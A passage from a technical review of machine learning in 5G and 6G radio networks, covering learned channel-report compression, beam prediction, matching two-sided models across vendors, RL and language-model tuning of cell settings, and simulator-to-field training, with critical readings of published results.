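Korpi and colleagues also measured throughput, with the device in a vehicle at ten outdoor locations, either parked or moving slowly. Learned reports raised downlink throughput by more than 60% on average. However, the baseline was a basic codebook report, which is far shorter than 2,560 bits and has one precoder for the whole 100 MHz. The learned report had a separate precoder for each slice. Korpi and colleagues doubt that the finer slicing explains much of the gain, but they give no throughput comparison with the detailed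 codebook, which also works slice by slice. The test is good evidence that learned compression works on real radio equipment, but weaker evidence that an operator already using the detailed codebook would gain close to 60%.

### Predicting a channel that has already changed

A compressed report goes out of date as fast as an ordinary one. 5G devices typically report every 40 to 160 milliseconds, according to Huang and colleagues. In 40 milliseconds, even a pedestrian walking at 3 km/h moves about 0.4 wavelengths at 3.5 GHz, close to the half wavelength that can change how the reflections add up. An old report stays partly useful for longer when the signal arrives from a few dominant directions, but a precoder tuned to the exact pattern of reflections soon stops matching it.

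A model can predict the channel because it changes in a regular way over short periods. While a device moves at a steady speed, the phase of each reflection changes at a steady rate that depends on the speed and the angle of arrival. A model can learn to estimate these rates from a series of past measurements and use them to extrapolate. The prediction fails when the paths change, for example when the device turns a corner or a bus drives past, and noise in the measurements limits how far ahead the model can predict.

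3GPP targets channel predictions 4 and 8 milliseconds ahead, a small part of a 40-millisecond gap between reports. Predicting that far ahead can make up for the delay between measuring and transmitting, but a fast-moving device still has to measure often. The device sends its prediction in an existing codebook format, so the base station can use it without a matching model.

### Guessing the best beam from a few measurements

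A base station with 64 narrow beams normally has to sweep through all of them to find the best one. With beam prediction, it sends reference signals on only 16, which cuts the measurements by three-quarters, and a model uses those 16 signal strengths to predict which of the 64 beams is best. This works because the signal reaches the device from only a few directions, and a beam that points slightly to one side still delivers part of it. The pattern of strong and weak readings can indicate the best direction even if no measured beam points that way. A second version uses past measurements to predict which beam will be best a moment later.

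3GPP asked its member companies to simulate the idea for TR 38.843, its first study of AI on the air interface. The results below come from *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023), a late draft of that study. Throughput is relative to a full sweep of all beams.

| Measure | 1 in 4 beams measured | 1 in 8 beams measured |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks the exact best beam | About 60% to over 90% of the time; at least 80% in 16 of 26 results | About 50% to over 80%; above 80% in 4 of 20 results |
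| Strongest measured beam is the exact best beam | About 25% | About 12.5% |
| Average throughput with the model | 96–99% (3 results) | 85% and 98% (2 results) |
| Throughput of the worst-served 5% of users | 95–97% (2 results) | 70% and 84% (2 results) |

Accuracy at picking the best beam overstates how much the model improves throughput. Choosing the strongest of the measured beams finds the exact best beam only a quarter of the time, but in one company's simulation it delivered 89% of the full sweep's throughput, because a neighbouring beam is often nearly as good. The model raised this to between 96% and 99%. For the same reason, most companies found that with a quarter of the beams measured, the model's choice was within 1 dB of the best at least about 90% of the time.

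*5G-Advanced AI/ML Beam Management*, a 2024 simulation study, found that users at the edge of a cell lost the most throughput as the number of measured beams fell. The study's explanation is that well-placed users may have several strong beams, so a wrong guess doesn't reduce their throughput. One remedy is for the model to predict a shortlist of beams, which the device then measures. With a quarter of the beams measured, a shortlist of two included the best beam more than 90% of the time in 14 of 21 results, and measuring two extra beams out of 64 adds little overhead.

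The companies in the 3GPP study also assumed ideal measurements, with no errors, no rounding, and readings even from beams too weak for a real phone to detect. At high frequencies, phones have their own beams. Some companies assumed that the phone was already using its best match for the best base station beam, which it could not know before finding that base station beam. When one company dropped this assumption, its accuracy fell from 97.3% to 76.4%, although another company saw almost no change. One company's accuracy was more than 90% with all users outdoors but less than 80% with four-fifths of them indoors.

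In *Generalizable and Robust Beam Prediction for 6G Networks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a harder task, choosing among 256 beams from 16 measurements. They simulated districts of four US cities, trained a model in one city and tested it in the others. At an SNR of 20 dB (SNR is SINR without the interference), a model trained in New York picked the exact best beam 84% of the time in Los Angeles, 88% in Houston and 67% in Chicago. Models trained in the city where they were tested scored 8 to 10 percentage points higher, at 94%, 96% and 76%. The New York model still beat a conventional search that starts with broad beams and narrows down, which scored between 36% and 64% in the same three cities.

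Two of the simpler networks in the comparison did worse than the conventional search in most of the unfamiliar cities, so the design of the model matters. The gain in data rate was again smaller than the gain in accuracy. When models were trained and tested in the same city, their data rate was roughly 50–60% higher than the conventional search's at 0 dB but only 7–17% higher at 20 dB. Each simulated city had one base station, and all the base stations had the same antennas. Neighbouring cells in a live network can differ in beam shape or transmit power, which Ericsson's *How we're solving the standardization challenges of tomorrow's AI-driven networks* gives as a reason why a model trained in one cell may not work in the next.

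### Why two good halves can fail together

Beam prediction and CSI prediction are one-sided. The model runs either in the device or in the base station, and its output is in a form the other end can already read, such as a beam number or a standard report, so one company can train, test and replace it. Learned compression is two-sided because it needs a decoder trained to read the encoder's bits.

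Suppose a phone maker and a base station maker each train an encoder and a decoder, and both pairs do well in the laboratory. In the field, the phone maker's encoder has to work with the base station maker's decoder, and the reconstruction fails. Training scores a pair only on how well it restores the precoder, so it doesn't fix what each of the 64 numbers sent from the encoder to the decoder represents. If an encoder swapped its third and tenth numbers and the decoder swapped them back, the pair's score would be the same. The numbers can be ordered in 64! ways, or about 10⁸⁹, so two companies that train separately have practically no chance of choosing the same order.

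The ordinary checks on a transmission would not detect this failure. The bits arrive intact, the checksum is correct, and the decoder produces a precoder that looks valid but points the wrong way. With eight antennas, a precoder unrelated to the true one would have an average similarity to it of only 1/8. The device cannot check the result because it does not have the decoder. More blocks fail, and the base station's link adaptation responds by lowering the MCS, so the user just gets a slow connection.

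Published accuracy figures often don't reflect the problem. *Contrastive Predictive Coding with Compression for Enhanced Channel State Feedback* (2026) reports that most studies still train both halves together on one side and then split them between device and base station, though a growing number train them separately.

### Ways to make the halves match

Companies can share examples instead of models. In the Nokia and Qualcomm test, Qualcomm trained an encoder and a temporary decoder together. It then gave Nokia a dataset of precoders, each paired with the numbers the encoder produced for it. Korpi and colleagues recommend hundreds of thousands of such pairs. Nokia trained its decoder on them without seeing Qualcomm's model, and the average similarity was 0.814, compared with 0.815 for Qualcomm's own encoder and decoder.

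A base station has to serve phones from many companies, and storing a separate decoder for each encoder would take a lot of memory. Nokia therefore also trained a single decoder for two encoders, with an extra input that identifies the encoder, and the similarity fell only to 0.806. But both encoders came from Qualcomm, so the result does not cover phone makers with different hardware and different training data. When a phone maker changes its encoder, the base station maker has to retrain the shared decoder and check that it still works for every older phone. Training the decoder first and sharing its data with phone makers shifts this work to them. Whichever side trains first, the companies have to protect the data or use synthetic channels, because measured channels contain some information about a user's surroundings.

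Another remedy is for 3GPP to standardise a reference model. A phone maker would train its encoder against the reference decoder, and a base station maker would train its decoder against the reference encoder, so neither would have to reveal anything to the other. Huang and colleagues point out that 3GPP must first agree on the reference, which then limits how far companies can adapt their models to particular surroundings, and that better architectures have to wait for a new version of the standard. Two products that each match the reference well can also match each other less well, because their errors add up. Huang and colleagues therefore want 3GPP to test candidate references with separately developed encoders and decoders.

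With model transfer, the network sends the device an encoder trained together with the network's own decoder, so the two are sure to match. But the encoder has to run on many different chips, and the network would have to store and manage versions for all of them. Ericsson, which sells the base stations that would have to do this, prefers to have device models delivered over an ordinary data connection, without the network storing or training them. 3GPP is studying a compromise in which the encoder's owner shares its parameters with phone makers, who adapt the model to their own hardware before release. The phone maker keeps control, but the owner has to disclose the original encoder.

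The companies could also train both halves together over a link by exchanging gradients, which indicate how each output should change to reduce the error. 3GPP has given this approach low priority. *Rethinking the Foundations of Two-Sided AI Models for 6G* (Oh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulation that the encoder's owner could use the gradients to reconstruct the decoder's outputs with an error of about 3.5%. The paper proposes an alternative in which the encoder's owner changes the encoder's weights slightly at random and sends the outputs from before and after. The decoder's owner replies with a single number, the change in error. This reached similar accuracy in simulation and cut the data that the decoder's owner sends by a factor of more than 15,000. The companies still need a shared set of examples with known answers.

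Designers can also avoid the pairing by using a learned model only at the base station. In *Large and Small Model Collaboration for Air Interface* (2025), the device multiplies its channel measurements by a fixed random matrix to get a shorter list of numbers. The base station roughly inverts the multiplication and uses a neural network to clean up the result. The two ends need to agree only on the matrix. This approach probably reduces accuracy, because a random matrix uses as many bits for rare kinds of channel as for common ones.

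### When the surroundings change

Even a correctly matched pair can fail on channels unlike those in its training data. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for mobile networks*, trained four compression models on a simulated conference room and tested them at a simulated street intersection, with the data compressed to a quarter of its size. The largest model's squared error was 26% of the channel's total energy, compared with 0.6% when the same model was trained on outdoor data. The three smaller models had errors of 13–16%. Further training on outdoor data reduced the largest model's error to 0.3%, lower than with outdoor training alone.

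The Nokia and Qualcomm test gave a much milder result. At the ten outdoor locations, models trained on indoor measurements raised throughput by 66.5% on average, compared with 61.8% for models trained on outdoor ones. Korpi and colleagues think this is because their outdoor training data had unusually little noise, so the models had not learned to cope with it. The two studies also differed in method. Gao and colleagues measured the error in the full channel and used different carrier frequencies indoors and outdoors, whereas Korpi and colleagues compressed only precoders, measured throughput and used the same equipment throughout.

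A model trained on both kinds of data had the best average gain, 67.5%, but at one location without a direct path it gained 28%, compared with 47.5% for the outdoor model.

The 3GPP study found large losses of accuracy in positioning, where a model estimates a device's location from the pattern of reflections it receives. Companies trained models in one simulated layout of obstacles and moved them to another. After further training with 1.3–2.5% of a full dataset from the new layout, the error was still 3 to 11 times that of a model trained there from scratch. Matching that model took about as much data as training from scratch. The extra training also worsened performance in the original layout, so an operator would have to keep the old model for the old site.

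### Learned receivers, pilots and constellations

Learned models can also process the radio signal itself. A receiver normally uses pilots, reference signals mixed in with the data, to work out how the path has distorted a transmission. It then matches each received symbol to a constellation, the set of signal points that stand for different bit patterns. A neural network that does this with ordinary 5G signals is one-sided, meaning that only the receiver changes, so a supplier can install it without telling anyone. Sending fewer pilots makes room for data but requires cooperation, because the transmitter has to leave some pilots out. *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (2026), by Lin of NVIDIA, suggests using one bit in the control message to switch between the normal pilots and a sparser pattern.

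Oh and colleagues removed the pilots entirely. On a testbed with a software-defined device and a 5G base station, a neural network in the device turned coded bits directly into learned symbols, and another in the base station recovered the bits for the ordinary 5G decoder. The system carried real internet traffic with round-trip times of 10–20 milliseconds, and the same base station could serve conventional 5G devices. At low SNR, uplink throughput was more than four times that of conventional 5G, but this figure comes from a modelled rural channel, not a field measurement. A conventional receiver cannot use its usual method on a signal without pilots, so both ends must switch together to return to conventional 5G.

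### What the standards cover

Release 19, the latest completed set of 5G specifications, supports learned beam management, CSI prediction and positioning, according to 3GPP's overall description of 5G radio. The release covers beam prediction both from a subset of beams and from past measurements. 3GPP left CSI compression at the study stage in Release 19 because it wanted a better trade-off between performance and complexity, as well as a way to train models across companies.

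In June 2025, 3GPP approved work to extend compression in 5G under Release 20, according to Huang and colleagues. The work will specify a two-sided model, with the encoder in the device and the decoder in the base station. The initial version compresses each snapshot of the channel without using earlier ones. The work includes shared datasets, reference models and encoder parameters to match the two halves, along with procedures for pairing, monitoring and fallback. 3GPP is also preparing a standard test decoder that phone makers can use to check their encoders.

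For 6G, Lin proposes that 3GPP standardise the behaviour of learned functions and leave the models to the companies. A versioned "profile" would define what a model's output means, the conditions under which it is valid, and the conventional method to fall back on. A model could also output a confidence level, which Release 19 does not define in a way that works across suppliers. "90% confident" would have to mean the same measurable success rate whichever company made the model. A two-sided model would still need an identifier to confirm that its halves belong together, and the companies would still have to choose one of the methods above to make them match.

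## Tuning settings that affect a whole cell

Antenna tilt, power control and the thresholds devices use to choose cells affect everyone in a cell, and changing them also affects neighbouring cells. Operators usually choose these settings with planning software and then adjust them by hand, which is slow. In *Continual Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Data Efficient Wireless Network Optimisation*, Hasan, Agapitos and colleagues (2024) report that a cell has more than 500 configurable parameters, so engineers at a new site tune them in small groups. Each group takes 7 days of data collection and 10 days of optimisation, so three groups in a row take more than seven weeks.

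### How each setting reaches the neighbours

An antenna on a mast points slightly below the horizon, at an angle called the downtilt. If the antenna is 30 metres above flat ground, the centre of its beam reaches the ground about 285 metres away at a downtilt of 6° and about 570 metres away at 3°. Reducing the downtilt extends coverage but causes more interference in neighbouring cells. Increasing it reduces this interference but can leave a coverage gap at the border between cells.

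*Site-Specific Cell Shaping* (Xu, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses a common antenna model in which the loss in decibels is 12 · (d/β)², where d is the angle from the centre of the beam and β is the beamwidth. With a vertical beamwidth of 8°, a user 4° from the centre loses 3 dB and a user 8° away loses 12 dB. If a building blocks the direct path, aiming at a wall that reflects the signal may help more than aiming at the users, but the same reflection can carry interference into the next cell.

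Raising a cell's transmit power strengthens its signal everywhere, including in neighbouring cells. If every cell adds 3 dB and interference is much stronger than noise, the SINR hardly changes, but the operator pays more for electricity.

In the uplink, each device works out its own power from values that the base station sends. For a fixed bandwidth, the main part of the formula is

P = min(P_max, P₀ + α · PL)

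PL is the path loss, which is how much the signal weakens on its way to the base station, in decibels. P_max is the device's power limit, usually 23 dBm (200 milliwatts). With α = 1, signals from all devices below their limit arrive at the base station with the same power, P₀. With α = 0.8, a device with 10 dB more path loss raises its power by only 8 dB, so its signal arrives 2 dB weaker but interferes less with neighbouring cells. The base station can also raise or lower each device's power until its signal reaches a target SNR. Raising P₀, α or the target doesn't help devices already at their limit, and they may suffer from the extra interference when neighbouring cells raise these settings.

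Reselection thresholds change which cell an idle device chooses, without changing the radio signals. Operators give some cells higher priority than others. A device moves to a higher-priority cell once that cell's signal passes a threshold, even if its current cell is stronger. It moves to a lower-priority cell only if its current signal has dropped below one threshold and the new signal is above another. Between cells of equal priority, the new cell must be stronger by a set margin. The device usually starts its next download in the cell it has chosen, so these thresholds also spread the load between cells.

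The table shows the effect of moving each setting in one direction. Moving it the other way generally has the opposite effect.

| Change | Coverage | Interference | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less downtilt | Extends farther, may weaken near the mast | Rises in neighbouring cells | Moves from neighbours to this cell |
| More cell power | Improves throughout the cell | Rises in neighbouring cells | Moves from neighbours to this cell |
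| Higher P₀, α or uplink SNR target | Uplink improves, up to the device's power limit | Rises at neighbouring base stations | No direct change |
| Lower threshold for entering a cell | Same signal, but more devices use it where it is weak | Changes only as traffic moves | Moves from neighbours to this cell |

Engineers therefore cannot tune one cell at a time. With 20 candidate settings per cell, ten neighbouring cells have 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, combinations. Aroua, Arouk and Alizadeh of Ericsson Research and the University of Lyon point out in *Hybrid AI for AI-Native RAN Control* (2026) that the slow settings also determine the conditions in which faster control works. A new tilt changes the SINR available to link adaptation, so a learned MCS controller may encounter channel conditions that did not occur in its training. Separate tuning applications can also counteract each other,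 for example if one increases the downtilt to reduce interference and another raises the power to restore coverage.

### Learned reselection thresholds in a simulated city

*Cells on Autopilot* (Illian, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) presents CellPilot, an RL controller for reselection thresholds. Data from a large Brazilian operator suggested that these thresholds matter a lot. Across 15 cells in one city, a cell's throughput per user differed by up to a factor of two between two configurations, although the number of devices differed by only 9%.

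CellPilot observes how much bandwidth each cell has free and how many active devices it serves, along with averages for the whole area. It keeps the last ten observations so that it can tell rising load from falling load. A neural network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons then chooses six values: four signal thresholds and two margins. All cells in the area share these values, and the cells' priorities stay fixed. In most experiments, the reward was

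r = 0.4 · (T/T̄ − 1) + 0.4 · (σ̄/σ − 1) + 0.2 · E

T is the total throughput, σ is the standard deviation of throughput between cells, and the bars mark running averages from earlier attempts at the same scenario. E is a similar term for throughput per device, weighted more heavily when many devices are active. If the controller raises total throughput 10% above its recent average, the first term contributes 0.04. As the controller improves, the running average rises, so the reward falls towards zero, which the researchers took as a sign that training had converged.

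The simulator used the real positions, directions and frequencies of cells in Petrópolis, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The researchers trained the controller on 100 scenarios, each with 500 stationary users who switched between idle and active about every five seconds. They then tested it in 100 new scenarios against the better of the operator's two threshold configurations. They used public guides to fill in missing values.

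| Test | Throughput gain over the operator's thresholds |
|---|---|
| 15 cells, 100 training scenarios | 121% |
| 15 cells, 500 training scenarios | 167% |
| 15 cells, 500 training scenarios, street users moving at 30 km/h | 125% |
| 48 cells, trained on the same 48 | 82% |
| 15 cells, trained to update every 10 seconds | 139% |
| 15 cells, trained to update every second but updating every 10 | 56% |

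The gain also persisted in a second 15-cell area that was not used to train the controller. But in the 48-cell area, the balance of load between cells improved by only 3%, even though the researchers had raised the weight of that term from 0.4 to 0.95. The controller uses one set of thresholds for all 48 cells, so it cannot move devices away from one particular busy cell.

The headline figure of 167% depends heavily on a simple radio model. The simulator ignores interference between cells, so moving devices to an emptier cell uses its spare bandwidth without worsening service in neighboring cells. It also assumes that signals weaken as they would in empty space, by 6 dB each time the distance doubles. Signals usually weaken faster in built-up areas, so a device there has fewer usable cells.

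The baseline may also be unfair to the operator. The paper lists the baseline's minimum signal level as −60 dBm, but 4G and 5G cells broadcast this level as half its value in dBm, so a broadcast value of −60 means −120 dBm. If the simulator used the broadcast values as dBm, the operator's thresholds were much stricter in the simulation than in the real network, which could have inflated the gain.

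Even the slowest updates in these tests came every ten seconds, whereas operators leave such thresholds unchanged for hours or months. Devices would have to reread the broadcast values after every change, and the controller would need fresh load data from every cell. Illian and colleagues are looking for operators to try CellPilot in a real network. A useful first trial would keep one learned set of thresholds for a whole day, since much of the benefit may come from better fixed values.

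### Uplink power on a private 5G network

In *BLINC*, Prasad, Polese and Melodia (2026) tuned uplink power on real equipment. Their private indoor 5G network had one radio unit and two devices, one in plain view and the other in a corridor behind a thick wall. They tried all 20 combinations of five P₀ values and four target SNRs, and collected 87,796 measurements over 21 days.

BLINC learns a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. One chain runs from P₀ to the received power, then to the SNR and the MCS. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend only on its direct causes, so the probability of any full set of values is the product

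P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ P(vᵢ | causes of vᵢ)

For example, with P₀ at −102 dBm, the received power is in the medium range with probability 0.51 and in the low range with probability 0.40. To recommend a setting, BLINC computes the expected throughput and BLER for all 20 combinations under current conditions and picks the one with the best weighted score.

The arrows are hard to learn from data because a correlation does not show which variable is the cause. Prasad and colleagues therefore asked a language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which arrows must exist and which cannot (for instance, throughput cannot change P₀ by itself). They repeated the question and kept the answers given in more than half of the runs. With these constraints, the method found 10 of the 14 arrows that the researchers had drawn from their knowledge of 5G. The same search without the language model found 5, and a different statistical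 method found 8. Each run took 47 to 109 seconds, but the control loop does not use the language model afterwards.

The abstract reports 63.5% higher throughput "over data-only baselines", but the list of contributions gives default configurations as the baseline. The results section shows that the gain is measured against the default configuration. The data-only methods appear in the comparison of arrows, which measures accuracy, not throughput.

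| | P₀ | Target SNR | Throughput | BLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of the radio software | −90 dBm | 12 dB | About 32.6 Mbit/s | 29.3% |
| BLINC's choice | −90 dBm | 20 dB | 53.3 Mbit/s | 9.6% |

The abstract's "19.7% reduction" in BLER is a fall of 19.7 percentage points, so BLINC cut the error rate by about two-thirds. Its only change was to raise the target SNR by 8 dB. Against a second default, with P₀ at −96 dBm and a target of 28 dB, the throughput gain was 9.7%. The large gain therefore shows mainly that 12 dB was a poor target for this building. An engineer who tried all 20 combinations would probably have found a similar setting, and the researchers had already tried them all to collect their data. A causal model should be more useful when there are too many combinations to test.

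The amount of traffic the devices generated, rather than the radio, may also have limited the measured throughput. The devices generated 50 Mbit/s, and BLINC's three highest-scoring settings all delivered between 51 and 54 Mbit/s, counted at the physical layer, where headers add to the total.

Prasad and colleagues also tested the setting that had performed best in the first experiment on users with poor reception only. Throughput and BLER were both significantly worse than with the default. For these users, BLINC recommended a P₀ of −84 dBm and a target of 12 dB, which gave a modest improvement. An operator who chose a setting based on the average across all users could therefore make service worse for those with the weakest signal.

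### Uplink tuning on KDDI's commercial network

The rApp that Ericsson tested with the Japanese operator KDDI adjusts much the same settings as BLINC. According to Ericsson's product page, it detects cells with uplink interference and recommends new values of P₀ and α. Ericsson's *Performance Optimizers* (2022) describes an earlier optimiser for the same parameters, part of a product that operators had used since 2021.

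The KDDI trial ran in the first quarter of 2026 in an area with about 1,500 5G cells and 1,300 4G cells. Ericsson (2026) reports in its press release of 11 May that average throughput rose by 9.6% on 4G and 3.1% on 5G while uplink traffic grew by 10%. The application changed settings only in the cells that carried most of the traffic. Ericsson mentions no comparison group of unchanged cells, so part of the increase in throughput could come from other changes in the network or in how people used it.

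The 5G SINR rose by 27%. If that figure refers to the linear ratio rather than its decibel value, the gain is only about 1 dB, roughly the gap between neighbouring MCS settings. It would raise the theoretical maximum data rate by about 9% at an SINR of 10 dB and by about 5% at 20 dB. The benefit is smaller still if users have little to send, because a phone uploading a short message does not use the extra capacity.

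### Why the gains shrink in a tuned network

The gain from tuning depends heavily on the starting settings, as BLINC's two baselines show most clearly. On the same equipment, the same method gained 63.5% over one default and 9.7% over another. Commercial operators have mostly eliminated the worst settings through years of tuning, but a new private network often still runs on its software's defaults. A simulator can also make an operator's thresholds look worse than they are.

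Interference is another reason. BLINC's network had one radio unit and therefore no neighbouring cells to disturb. Raising the target SNR by 8 dB makes a device transmit at about six times the power, unless it reaches its power limit. In a network like KDDI's, that power would reach other base stations, and if their devices raised their own power in response, much of the benefit would disappear. An optimiser for a commercial network has to find settings whose benefit to one cell outweighs the harm to its neighbours.

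The best settings are also harder to find on a live network than in a simulator. Hasan and colleagues collected data from 966 live 5G cells by changing parameters at random every hour for five days. Trends and daily patterns explained only about half of the variation in throughput, and the rest was noise. A 3% improvement in throughput is hard to detect amid that much noise. A simulator can replay the same users and traffic with different settings, so even small improvements are visible.

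The error in a model's predictions can be larger than the effect of a tilt change. *A Foundation Model for Large-Scale Wireless Network Planning, Operation and Optimization* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts coverage after changes to tilt, power or beams. When the researchers hid the data of some cells, its predictions of their signal strength were off by 4.72 dB on average, or about a factor of three. By comparison, with a vertical beamwidth of 8°, two degrees of tilt change the signal of a user 4° from the centre by less than 4 dB. Some of the model's error may cancel when it compares two tilts for the same cell, but an operator would still need to check a predicted improvement with measurements. Researchers who apply RL to tilt also build in safety limits.

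Samsung (2026) reported larger gains from another application, which it tested on hundreds of cells in KDDI's commercial 5G network in and around Tokyo. Downlink throughput in peak hours rose by 31% on average and by up to 52% in dense urban areas. Samsung doesn't say in its release which parameters the application changed, but it contrasts the approach with the usual practice of giving whole clusters of cells the same settings. Shared settings probably left more room for improvement than individually tuned ones would have. The figures also cover only downlink throughput in peak hours, when better settings matter most, so they do not contradict the 3.1% in Ericsson's trial.

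### Language models that set goals

A language model can turn an instruction such as "improve service at the edge of these cells, but keep handovers reliable" into targets for other software. Most proposals keep the model outside the time-critical loop because it is slow and because its output can be well worded and still break a limit, such as a maximum power. In *LLM-Driven Large-Scale Spectrum Access* (2026), a study of sharing spectrum among users, a language model took 7.2 to 7.8 seconds per decision, whereas conventional methods take milliseconds.

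Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G*, divide the work as follows:

1. The operator states a goal with limits. In one example, spectral efficiency at the cell edge must reach 2.4, transmit power must stay at or below 35 dBm, and at least 99% of handovers must succeed.
2. Ordinary software checks the request against fixed rules.
3. The language model breaks the goal into tasks and picks a specialised controller for each from a list of what the controllers can do and how well they have performed recently.
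4. Each controller accepts its task or rejects it, for example because it cannot act as often as the task requires.
5. The controllers choose the radio settings and report their progress.

The language model never sets a radio parameter directly. If it fails, the controllers keep using their last goals, so the network loses some optimisation but keeps running. In the researchers' tests on a single workstation, step 3 took up to 0.85 seconds in 95% of cases, while one decision by a fast controller took about 0.2 milliseconds. The tests used emulated controllers and left out network delays, so they show that this division of labour can run fast enough, but not that it improves service.

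Another way to set goals is to change the weight an optimiser gives each aim. In *Optimization-as-a-Service via Multi-Agent Large Language Model for Radio Access Networks* (2026), language-model agents raised the weight on throughput from about 0.45 to 0.87 as the number of devices grew from 10 to 190, and put more weight on saving energy when the network was quiet. A simple rule based on load could do something similar, so any advantage of a language model would have to come from handling requests that no rule covers.

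*An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents* (2026) describes an xApp in which a language model with 8 billion parameters turns changing requirements into traffic-control settings, which ordinary software checks before use. On a 5G testbed, the xApp scored an average of 0.91 for meeting the requirements, compared with 0.52 for a fixed configuration, and it still scored about 0.88 when the radio channel was degraded. This is the most direct measured evidence from 2026 that a language model can help with this kind of control, but a fixed configuration is a weak baseline when requirements keep changing. The researchers left the harder case of several devices with conflicting requirements to future work.

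The language model can propose tilt settings itself because there is plenty of time to check them. In the system by Xu and colleagues, one agent proposes downtilts and beamwidths from a list of patterns the antenna can produce. A ray-tracing program then simulates how radio waves travel around a 3D model of the buildings and calculates how many users would fall below a minimum SINR. A second agent analyzes the results, for example by identifying a base station that interferes with a street served by another, and suggests what to try next. The system runs for up to 20 rounds and keeps the best configuration so far, so a bad suggestion wastes only computing time.

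Xu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 600-metre stretch of Cambridge Street in Boston with five base stations, and on a second simulated street with four. They chose the settings using 1,000 user positions and evaluated them on ten other sets of positions. The method left fewer users below the minimum SINR than the competing methods did. But the search and the evaluation used the same model of the buildings, so the test does not measure how the settings would perform if the model were wrong about a wall or a tree.

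## Training for unfamiliar cells and fitting the model into a base station

Much of the research on learned MCS controllers has the same weakness as the Boston study of antenna patterns. Researchers train and test the policy in one simulator, but an operator needs a policy that also works in thousands of cells nobody has simulated and runs on the processor already inside each base station.

### Simulator, logs or live network

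In a simulator, a policy can make millions of mistakes without affecting anyone, but it may come to depend on details of the simulator that real cells do not share. Logs from a live network contain data from real channels and phones, and training on them disturbs no users, but they only show the results of the old rule's choices. Training in the live network avoids both problems, but users get worse service whenever the policy experiments.

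Demirel and colleagues trained their large MCS policy with 40 copies running in parallel, each of which picked a random MCS for a fixed share of transmissions. The share ranged from less than 0.02% to 40% across copies and averaged about 5.5%. Random choices do no harm in a simulator, but few operators would allow them with paying customers, because a random MCS is often much too fast or too slow for the channel.

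You and colleagues trained their controller while it was running on their laboratory testbed. A training step takes about 6 milliseconds, too long to fit between transmissions, so one copy of the neural network chooses the MCS while a separate program trains another copy on recent transmissions. The program sends the new weights to the first copy every half second. In simulations based on channels recorded on the testbed, the controller needed about 12,000 one-millisecond slots, or 12 seconds, to settle. That is acceptable for a device downloading a large video file, as in their tests, but a phone would finish loading a web page long before the controller settled. A practical controller would have to reuse what it learned from one device when it serves the next.

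### What simulators leave out

Custom simulators often omit retransmissions, control messages and processing delays. *MORPH* (Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training three controllers to divide a 5G cell's spectrum between three types of service. The controllers differed only in where their training throughput figures came from: a simulator of the radio signal alone, measurements from a complete 5G software stack, or an equal mix of the two.

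In tests on the software stack, the controller trained on the mix did best for the priority service in each of three scenarios, though this sometimes made another service worse. It beat even the controller trained only on measurements from that stack, likely because the researchers had measured only a device using the whole channel and scaled the results down in proportion for smaller shares. The tests were also limited because the stack passed signals between base station and device in software, and only one device was active at a time.

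*Sim2Field* (Ford, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) tested over the air at Samsung how the choice of training channels affects a neural network that estimates the uplink channel from pilots. The network is trained by supervised learning rather than trial and error. The phone was in a laboratory, 15 metres from the radio unit and without a direct path to it. The link reached 19 Mbit/s with a model trained on 3GPP's generic channels, and 20 Mbit/s when simulated channels from other places were added to the training data. With a model trained on a 3D simulation of the same room, it reached 22 Mbit/s, 16% more than with the generic model. People moving through the room made the results hard to repeat, so the difference between 19 and 20 Mbit/s may not be meaningful.

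The radio equipment also contributed to the gap. Typical signal power differed by up to 1.5 dB between the antennas of Samsung's radio unit, and ordinary channel models do not include this difference. Leaving it out of the training data made the estimate up to 0.65 dB less accurate in simulation, and leaving out small timing errors made it up to 0.79 dB less accurate.

*How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) reviews two ways to deal with simulator error. Engineers can calibrate the simulator with measurements from the real site, and they can train the model in a way that allows for the remaining error. One such training method uses mostly simulated data, estimates the simulation's error from a small set of real measurements, and corrects the training objective by that amount.

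### Varying the simulated network

With domain randomisation, engineers change the simulated network at random between training runs instead of trying to make one simulation exact. A policy suited to only one configuration then receives a poor reward. For example, if every simulated user walks, a policy can safely use a channel report several milliseconds old. Once some users travel at motorway speed, using old reports causes failures, so the policy has to learn when a report is still useful.

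Demirel and colleagues varied the cell radius from 166 to 1,200 metres, the bandwidth from 20 to 100 MHz and the transmit power from 20 to 100 watts. They also varied the antennas, the number of users, their speed, the share of users indoors and the type of traffic. Four types of receiver represented phones that estimate the channel with differing accuracy. The main training run covered 240,000 scenarios of five seconds each, or almost two weeks of simulated network time.

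The paper describes three difficulties:

- The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of varied parameters. Chosen independently, the values in the paper allow well over a million combinations, and the main run used 1,500 of them.
- Random choices can produce impossible networks, such as a channel that doesn't weaken the signal at all, so engineers have to set sensible limits.
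- Rewards vary so much between scenarios that training can become unstable. Starting with easy scenarios and adding variety gradually can help.

Randomisation also covers only what the simulator can represent. Here the carrier frequency stayed at 3.5 GHz, so the training did not cover a 6G cell at 7 GHz, where the channel changes twice as fast for the same user speed. Varying the cell size would not expose the model to a hardware fault like the one at Samsung if the simulator lacks that fault.

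### A specialised and a generalised policy

Demirel and colleagues tested whether varied training helps by training two policies with the same neural network and the same number of simulated networks. The generalised policy trained on the full range of scenarios. The specialised policy trained only on the configurations used in the steady-load and high-speed tests below, with different random draws and with users who always had data waiting.

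| Simulated test | Generalised policy, throughput gain over OLLA | Specialised policy |
|---|---|---|
| One user in one cell | 2–5.5%, depending on distance | Smaller gains, and a loss near the base station |
| Steady load | About 10% or more | About the same as the generalised policy |
| Bursty traffic | About 8% | Roughly a quarter of the generalised policy's gain |
| Users at 100–200 km/h | About 20% | About the same as the generalised policy |
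| Mixed traffic in nine cells | About 6% | Roughly half the generalised policy's gain |

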